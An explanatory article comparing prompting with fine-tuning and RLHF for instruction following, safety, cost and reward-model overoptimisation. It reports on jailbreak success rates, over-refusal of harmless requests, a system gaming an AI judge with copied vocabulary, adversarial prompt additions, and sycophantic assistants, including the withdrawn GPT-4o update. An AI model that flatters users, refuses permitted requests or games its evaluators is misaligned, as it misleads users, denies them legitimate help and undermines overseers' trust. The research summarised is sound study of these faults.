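The average safety scores are easier to interpret if we assume that every answer got either 5 or 1. The base model with only a template would then have failed on 86% of the harmful requests, URIAL with three demonstrations on 18%, and URIAL with eight on less than 1%, or one or two answers out of 200. Even a model with no failures in 200 tries could have a true failure rate of about 1.5%. The requests came from existing datasets, so nobody had adapted them to get round URIAL's prompt, as Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers could have done.

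### The second question

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 conversations, each with a request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
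| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Base models prompted with URIAL outscored their tuned versions only on first turns, and only for Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Averaged over both turns, Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after tuning, and nearly three quarters of that gap came from the second turn. Developers' tuning had also improved. From the first version of Mistral-7B to the second, the tuned model's first-turn score rose by 0.75 points, while the prompted base model's fell by half a point. URIAL therefore did well in 2023 partly because the tuned models it was compared with were weaker.

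Each of URIAL's demonstrations contains only one question and one answer, and the more of them Zhao and colleagues put in the prompt, the worse the model did on second turns. Extending the three demonstrations to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the single exchanges and adding three two-turn examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71, still a point below the tuned version. Mistral-7B gained less. The support company should therefore put whole conversations in its prompt, including customers' follow-up messages and the answers to them.

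### Sampling settings and mismatched answers

Some of URIAL's apparent success came from its decoding settings rather than its demonstrations. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition, whereas MT-Bench normally uses some randomness for many questions. With Lin and colleagues' settings, Mistral-7B's base model scored 6.61 on first turns without any demonstrations, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. More random settings hurt the base model badly but had little effect on the tuned one. A base model gives some probability to many poor continuations, and random sampling will eventually pick one. Tuning removes much of that probability, so the settings matter less.

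Zhao and colleagues also paired the questions in the demonstrations with the wrong answers. In classification tasks, random labels had often done little harm, but here the answers mattered a great deal. These are first-turn scores:

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
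| Answers to other questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different type | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete demonstrations, so the model seems to learn mainly what a good answer looks like. Mismatched pairs could do worse than no demonstrations. If the model continues a pattern of answers in the wrong style, it will answer the user in that style too.

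### Equal data for prompting and fine-tuning

The tuned models in these comparisons had been trained on far more data than fits in a prompt. To remove this advantage, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned base models on between 3 and 4,000 examples from SkillMix, a high-quality dataset, and put up to 250 of the same examples in the prompt.

With Mistral-7B, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on first turns with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting levelled off. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. On second turns, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, even though SkillMix contains only single exchanges. Adding more examples to the prompt eventually lowered the second-turn score below that of the unprompted base model.

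A possible explanation is that a prompt full of single exchanges sets a pattern in which a new topic follows each answer, and a follow-up question breaks that pattern. Fine-tuning on the same exchanges doesn't put them next to each other in the context, so the model has no such pattern to follow.

Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth demonstration and kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples chosen the same way raised it to 7.81. The tuned version scored 8.27. Because they chose the examples using the test itself, some of the gain may not carry over, though the prompts also helped Llama-3.1-8B on a second benchmark. Both prompting and fine-tuning did much worse with lower-quality data.

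If these results hold for customer support, the company would get a better first reply from Llama-3.1-8B by putting 20 or 30 good examples in the prompt than by fine-tuning on all 500, but a worse reply to the customer's next message. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, so Lin and colleagues' results on a small set of requests remain the main evidence on whether a few demonstrations can make a base model safe.

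### A safety policy in the prompt or in the weights

Developers also use prompts to make a finished assistant safer. Wang and colleagues trace this to work from 2023, which found that a reminder in the system prompt helped models resist *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get around safety training. A company can add such a reminder, or a whole policy, as soon as a new risk appears, whereas training requires examples of the risk first.

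*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using the same written safety policy: putting it in the system prompt, fine-tuning on safe answers that a stronger model wrote to follow it, and using GRPO with a reward model that had access to it. The paper's own method is a modern form of context distillation. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over two tests with direct requests and two with jailbreaks. A harmless request counts as answered only if the model complies fully.

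| Version | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1.4% | 61.6% | 94.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.4% | 38.2% | 85.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.3% | 15.7% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 14.8% | 82.0% |
| Distillation | 0% | 13.9% | 88.8% |

The prompt worked almost as well as training against direct requests, but it left more than twice as many harmful answers to jailbreaks. This difference may explain why URIAL looked so safe while Anthropic's prompted models did not, since most of URIAL's test requests were direct. The policy worked better in larger models. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the prompt cut the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks from 47.1% to 14.6%, while distillation cut it to 6.0%.

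In the 2021 version of context distillation, the new model learned from ordinary text. Wu and colleagues instead have a strong model write requests that violate the policy, and the model they are training (the student) answers them without seeing the policy. A copy of the model that does see the policy (the teacher) then gives probabilities for each next token in the student's answer, and the student learns to match them. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, it can learn from the teacher how to stop partway. This could make its safety depend less on the first few tokens, although Wu and colleagues did not test that directly.

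They also swapped the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The 2021 loss averages over the teacher's probabilities, and theirs averages over the student's. Suppose the teacher refuses a request 60% of the time, suggests something safe 39.9% of the time and gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. Here are two possible students:

| Student | Refusal | Safe suggestion | Harmful answer | Loss, teacher's average | Loss, student's average |
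|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| B | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The 2021 loss favours student A, which keeps the teacher's mix of replies but is harmful a hundred times as often. The swapped version favours student B, because it heavily penalises any answer the student gives much more often than the teacher does. Student B is safer but offers fewer useful suggestions.

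A model already handles some requests safely, so not every request is worth training on. Wu and colleagues therefore train on the requests where the probability the student assigns to its own answer differs most from the probability it assigns to the teacher's. Compared with training on a random selection of the same size, this raised the share of jailbreaks the model withstood from 74% to 88% on one test and from 72% to 84% on the other.

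Distillation also preserved the model's other skills. Its score on a mathematics test was 53.4% before training, 54.2% after distillation and 40.4% after supervised fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they train on their own answers. These results come from the method's developers. All the tests used single questions, so it isn't known whether the distilled policy would hold up in a long conversation.

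### Refusing harmless requests

A model can become safer by refusing more requests, so safety scores should be reported with a measure of *over-refusal*, which means turning down harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model should answer a customer who asks how to kill the smell in a new pair of boots. Lin and colleagues found that the RLHF version of Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. URIAL seemed more balanced, but their safety score gave no credit for answering harmless questions, and they didn't measure over-refusal separately.

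Both training and prompts can make a model refuse harmless requests. *AlphaAlign* (2025) attributes this to "refusal shortcuts", in which a model memorises patterns that trigger a refusal instead of reasoning about why a request might be harmful. It uses reinforcement learning to encourage that reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, though, this method reduced the share of harmless requests that Qwen2.5-7B fully answered from 94.4% to 84.0%. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues listed forbidden topics in the prompt, models tended to assign harmless requests to a topic that didn't apply.

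Using a larger model didn't reduce unnecessary refusals. When a prompt let Qwen3 models look up safety rules, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 23.4% of harmless requests and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 28.4%. The larger model followed the rules more reliably when answering harmful requests, but it was no better at recognizing when they didn't apply.

In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, adding a single sentence to the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, a public dataset whose answers reason through safety rules, together with the dataset's harmless examples. The fine-tuned model handled 84.7% of harmful requests safely and refused 15.2% of harmless ones. The original model, with a short reminder in its prompt, handled 84.2% of harmful requests safely and refused 12.7% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning without the harmless examples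 raised the share of harmful requests handled safely to 91.2%, but it also raised mistaken refusals to 18.9%, so learning to imitate careful reasoning doesn't ensure that a model can tell when caution is needed.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to imitate a copy of itself that had a policy in its prompt. The distilled model refused less often than the prompted copy, probably because they trained it only on harmful requests, whereas a policy in the prompt is present for every request. In a test on finance, the original model answered 99.9% of harmless questions, compared with 99.3% after distillation and 85.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

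How much over-refusal matters depends on who uses the model. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests that look risky, of which 100 are harmful, and that Wu and colleagues' average rates for Qwen2.5-7B apply. Putting the policy in the prompt would prevent about 12 harmful answers but lose 83 full answers to harmless requests. Supervised fine-tuning would prevent 23 and lose 115, and distillation would prevent 25 and lose 50. A support desk probably receives far fewer harmful requests than this, so its customers would mostly notice a strict safety policy's refusals.

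## What does each method cost?

A company pays most of the cost of training before the model answers any requests, but it pays to process a long prompt with each request. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on how many requests the model will answer. Ghosh and colleagues gave fine-tuning and in-context learning the same examples, but noted that matching their computation is hard because fine-tuning uses it during training and in-context learning uses it at each request.

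Training requires labels, computation and engineers' time, but only once. A prompt adds input tokens to every call, delays the answer while the model processes them, and leaves less of the context for anything else.

### What InstructGPT cost

About 40 contractors supplied the labels for InstructGPT. OpenAI had demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts and rankings for 33,000. Another 31,000 prompts, used for PPO, needed no labels because the reward model scored the outputs. If each ranking took ten minutes, the rankings alone would have taken 40 contractors about three and a half weeks of full-time work.

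Ouyang and colleagues give the computation in petaflop/s-days. One of these is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF | 60 | 1.6% |

In the 2022 figures for InstructGPT, RLHF used 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but both used little compared with pretraining. Their shares are probably higher for current models. InstructGPT received a reward for each short reply, whereas a coding agent may take many steps before receiving one, and laboratories such as Xiaomi now do large reinforcement learning runs on such tasks.

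The few-shot prompt that OpenAI compared with InstructGPT took very little work to produce. Two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3 and submitted their best two. OpenAI used the prompt whose answers got the highest score from the reward model, so even this method relied on the contractors' rankings, which had been used to train that model. The prompt closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

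Training can also reduce the computation each call needs by allowing a smaller model to replace a larger one. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the smaller model needs less than a hundredth as much.

### When training pays for itself

Let $F$ be the one-off cost of training, $c_p$ the cost of a call with the long prompt, and $c_t$ the cost of a call to the trained model. After $N$ calls, prompting has cost $N c_p$ and training has cost $F + N c_t$. The two are equal when

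$$N = \frac{F}{c_p - c_t}$$

If the calls differ only in the prompt, the denominator is the prompt's length multiplied by the price of an input token.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reports bills for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, that work out to $0.40 per million input tokens and about four times that for output tokens. At the input price, URIAL's 1,011-token prompt, which made base models much more helpful and safer, would add $404 per million calls.

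A common rule of thumb for estimating the cost of a small fine-tuning job is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The rule works well for GPT-3, giving 6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The support company's 500 pairs contain about 100,000 tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them for three epochs would take $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or less than three minutes on a processor that performs 100 trillion per second. Chen's figures imply that an Nvidia A100, which runs at roughly that speed, rents for $1.50 an hour, so the computation would cost $1.50 even with a full hour for loading the model and repeating the run.

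Dividing $1.50 by $0.0004 gives a break-even point of 3,750 calls. If an engineer also spends $1,000 worth of time preparing the data and testing the result, the break-even point rises to about 2.5 million calls. A company making 200 calls a day would reach the first figure in under three weeks and the second in about 34 years, so for a job this small, the cost of people's time matters far more than the cost of computation.

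### Prompt caching

*Prompt caching* can reduce the cost of a long prompt. Because tokens attend only to earlier ones, the provider can store the keys and values for the start of a prompt and reuse them for later requests that begin with exactly the same text. This saves computation and shortens the wait for the first word of the answer, and providers pass on some of the saving as a discount.

Suppose cached tokens cost a quarter of the normal price. The table shows the break-even number of calls for URIAL's prompt and for a prompt containing all 500 of the company's pairs:

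| One-off cost of training | 1,011 tokens | 1,011 tokens, cached | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 3,700 | 15,000 | 38 | 150 |
| $100 | 247,000 | 989,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| $1,000 | 2.5 million | 9.9 million | 25,000 | 100,000 |

If the model's price were ten times as high, all these numbers would be a tenth as large. With caching, a short prompt is hard to beat on cost, but putting all 500 pairs in every prompt soon costs more than training.

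The discount applies only to the part of the prompt that stays the same, so the company should put its fixed examples first and the customer's message last. If it instead picks the examples most similar to each question, the text changes near the start and caching saves little. Providers also delete stored text eventually, so a company with few customers may often pay full price.

The formula also holds only if the trained model costs no more to run than the original, which is often untrue. Suppose a support request has 300 tokens and the reply has 200. Without the long prompt, the call costs $0.00044 at Chen's prices, and URIAL's prompt nearly doubles that. If the provider charges twice as much per token for a fine-tuned model, prompting is cheaper no matter how many calls you make. With caching, a 23% surcharge is enough to cancel the saving from dropping the prompt.

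Running the model on a rented A100 processor avoids the surcharge, but the rental costs $36 a day even if nobody writes in. The company's 200 daily calls would cost 17 cents through the provider, including URIAL's prompt.

A long prompt can offset its own cost by making answers shorter. In one experiment in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), software searched for a better prompt for a DeepSeek model solving mathematics problems. It found one that instructed the model to give only the final answer after its reasoning. Average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, average response time fell by 30%, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, saving 377 output tokens offsets the cost of about 1,500 prompt tokens.

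The space a prompt takes up matters less now that context windows are larger. URIAL's prompt would have filled half of GPT-3's context window, but it takes up only 0.1% of a million-token one.

### Human and AI labels

The company can fine-tune on its 500 answers without buying any labels, but the comparisons for RLHF may cost far more than the computation.

If a contractor earns $20 an hour and takes one minute to choose between two answers, each comparison costs about 33 cents, and 33,000 of them cost $11,000. At GPT-4.1-mini's price, a model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes a 100-token verdict costs $0.00056 per comparison, or about $18 for the whole set. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, the total rises to about $70. The wage, the time per comparison and the token counts are assumptions, but the gap is so wide that more realistic figures would hardly close it.

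The benefits of spending more money are less clear. OpenAI's contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while a second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't make contractors more consistent, although it may have improved their judgement of sensitive requests, which was one of its purposes. In Lin and colleagues' test of URIAL, people agreed with GPT-4 more often than either group of contractors agreed among themselves. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge, because the two studies used different answers and some pairs are much easier to compare than others.

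Paying more people to label each example can make human labels more accurate, but asking an AI model repeatedly may not improve its labels. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, at three times the price of one rater. Asking a model with the same 80% accuracy three times costs almost nothing, but if it makes the same mistakes each time, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

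AI judges can also become less reliable once a system is optimised to score well with them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a prompt change raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt contained vocabulary copied from the judge's preferred wording, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A developer who uses AI labels should therefore spend some of the saving on human checks. The support company could have a model compare thousands of answers and have its staff check a few hundred, including some from late in training.

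### Searching for a prompt instead of training

OpenAI's researchers searched for a good prompt by hand, and software can now do the same. *Automatic prompt optimisation* leaves the weights alone, tries out different prompts and keeps the ones that score best. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argued that this can beat reinforcement learning with far fewer attempts. Their method, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with a short prompt and repeats four steps:

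1. The software picks one of the prompts found so far. A prompt qualifies if it has the best score on at least one validation question, and it is more likely to be picked if it leads on many.
2. The model answers a small batch of training questions with this prompt. The software records its reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as a list of documents that a search failed to find.
3. A language model reads these records and rewrites the prompt.
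4. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, the software tests it on all the validation questions and adds it to the collection.

Picking from several good prompts in the first step keeps the search from getting stuck. On four benchmarks, GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points this way, compared with 6.1 when it always worked on the best prompt so far.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, measuring effort in *rollouts*. A rollout is one attempt at a question, including its scoring. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each benchmark.

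| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
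| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks and used about a sixth as many rollouts on average. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA had already found its final prompt after 678 rollouts.

Much of this advantage may come from the feedback. GRPO learns from a single number per attempt, while GEPA can use feedback that lists the missing documents. Wahi points out that richer feedback could help a search over either prompts or weights. GEPA can also use a rater's written reasons, whereas an ordinary reward model learns only from which answer the rater preferred. The GRPO runs used LoRA, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result with full fine-tuning.

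GRPO won on AIME by only nine correct answers out of 150 (30 problems, each repeated five times). Still, *p1* (2026) also found that GEPA barely outperformed the original model on similar problems. Writing an instruction that makes a model better at competition mathematics may be much harder than writing one that tells it which documents to look for.

When Chen later reran GEPA on the same six benchmarks, it again improved on the original prompt, raising the average from 51.1 to 62.5 with Qwen3-8B and from 50.2 to 61.1 with GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less certain, because Chen did not rerun GRPO. In Chen's tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 51.1 with the original prompt, above the 48.9 that Agrawal and colleagues reported after GRPO. The difference in set-up therefore changed the average by more than GRPO did. Wahi reports that *Naive Prompt Optimization*, another paper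 from 2026, found that GRPO did better on some tasks.

Chen also tested whether GEPA's search was necessary. In a simpler method, a model writes many prompts, each based on a few random examples, and the software keeps the best one. With GPT-4.1-mini, this matched GEPA's average score and cost $7.70 per benchmark instead of $11.34. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method scored higher on PUPA, HoVer and IFBench. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

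Using the new prompt can soon cost more than finding it. GEPA's prompts for GPT-4.1-mini were 984 to 2,309 tokens long, compared with 227 to 591 for the simpler method. Without caching, GEPA's 2,105-token prompt for HotpotQA costs $0.0008 per question. After about 13,500 questions, the total exceeds the average search cost of $11.34.

A search can also cost money and find nothing. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a budget of 250 calls returned the original prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of runs did. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as people did. Even after about 8,000 calls, it had found no prompt better than the original.

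A longer search can even make the result worse. When Chen extended the simpler method's search on LiveBench-Math, the validation score rose but the score on new questions fell. The more prompts a search tries, the more likely it is that the prompt it picks merely suits the validation questions. The support company should therefore set aside some of its 500 questions and use them only for a final test.

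### Access to weights and the cost of changes

Anyone who can send text to a model can change its prompt. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's ordinary service, at a total cost of $86 for all six benchmarks. Training requires either the model's weights or a tuning service that the provider chooses to offer, and that service may not support the method a company wants.

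A prompt is also easier to move to another model. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on the small Qwen3 8B and then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself. A company can therefore do much of its prompt optimisation on a cheap model, and may not have to start again when its provider replaces the model it uses. A LoRA adapter only fits the model it was trained on, so a company that changes models can reuse its training examples but has to repeat the training and testing.

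A prompt is also quicker to revise. When the company changes its time limit for returns, it can edit one line of the prompt, whereas a model trained on the old limit needs corrected examples and another training run. The run may cost only $1.50, but someone has to find every example that states or implies the old limit.

Restoring a saved version is easy with either method, but removing one unwanted effect of training while keeping the rest is much harder. Wahi notes that developers can inspect and compare versions of a prompt, but that it is difficult to trace a change in behaviour to a particular part of training. If replies become too apologetic after a prompt edit, the company can remove the new sentences one at a time. After fine-tuning, it may have to guess which examples caused the problem and retrain without them.

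But a prompt's effects can be hard to predict even when the prompt is easy to read. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. Adding a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of its answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. Editing a prompt takes seconds, but the company still needs to test the change on a good sample of customer questions, just as it would test a newly trained model.

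## Which faults come from optimising for human approval, and do prompts avoid them?

A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, so its scores are only a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. It can mispredict raters' choices, especially on text unlike its training data, and raters may prefer an answer that serves them badly. Training a language model on these scores reinforces whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model or the raters wrongly favour. Some of the resulting faults also appear in models that were never trained this way.

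### True reward and proxy reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is heavily optimised against a proxy reward model. Having people rate the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between answers, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

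They used PPO without a KL penalty and also *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the software returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

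The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the formula gives:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

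In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples, and a third of the benefit is gone by 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully at up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can explain only part of this. If true quality and error vary equally and independently, and both follow a bell curve, an answer that the proxy scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Such error would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. A decline requires another kind of error, such as the proxy overrating a type of answer that rarely appeared in its training comparisons.

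Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. The support company's 3,000 or more overlapping pairs might not be far above that threshold. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

Later work found the same decline without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these judgements with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier research for often taking the proxy as given. It treats the amount of preference data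 and the permitted divergence as separate budgets, so one can ask how far a given dataset allows a policy to move.

### Length and a convincing tone

A model can easily learn from ratings to favour length, because longer answers often contain more useful detail. In the 2024 study of direct alignment, smaller models and models with tighter KL limits relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is probably one of several features that training can exploit.

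Even a slight preference for length can have a large effect. Suppose two support replies are equally good, but the longer one scores 0.1 higher, which corresponds to raters choosing it 52.5% of the time. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the longer reply's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. If the two replies started out equally likely, the longer one would appear more than 99% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum but still shifts towards longer replies, so Rufus-Air's developers subtracted a penalty for long answers.

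A reward model can also score a persuasive wrong answer above a correct one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues made the test deliberately severe by picking each persuasive reply from 4,096 candidates using a similar reward model.

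Raters don't always reward confidence, though, as InstructGPT's hedging on simple questions suggests.

### Sycophancy in assistants and in preference data

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

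To see whether human ratings encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and used a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from the labels. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

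However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three preference datasets. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
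|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Most of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is thus fairly harmless. Voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website, strongly favour agreement where the user needs correcting. This preference disappears in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. The datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and raters, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most, but it does suggest that people don't always reward flattery. Even appropriate agreement may cause trouble if a reward model learns from it that agreement is good in general.

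### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a customer holds a false belief about the returns policy, and the reference model agrees with it with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. Under the optimal RLHF policy, the probability of agreement becomes

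$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. When optimisation is weak, this depends on whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

Suppose the reference model agrees half the time. Every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies have a reward of 0, but the tenth is so charming that it gets 3. Agreeing replies average only 0.3, yet the result depends on $\beta$:

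| | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of agreement | 50% | 45% | 52% | 85% |

Mild optimisation against the reward makes this model more accurate, but stronger optimisation makes it sycophantic. Checking only an early version would therefore mislead a developer about how later versions behave.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to raters' choices between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The gap depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement, so a majority for agreement doesn't always make the reward favour it. If 60% of raters prefer agreement on nine pairs of replies but only 1% do on a tenth, the nine contribute +3.65 in total and the tenth −4.60, so the reward favours correction overall. This result assumes that the reward model can fit raters' choices exactly.

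To see how common the problem is, they took a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested or defended a mistake, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned counterpart.

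The reward models still favoured correction on most questions, so human feedback often encourages it. The answers in the first test were also somewhat artificial, because Shapira and colleagues had instructed a model to agree or to correct. Sharma and colleagues also saw mixed effects with Claude 2's reward model. Biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes increased during reinforcement learning, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced the repetition.

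### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

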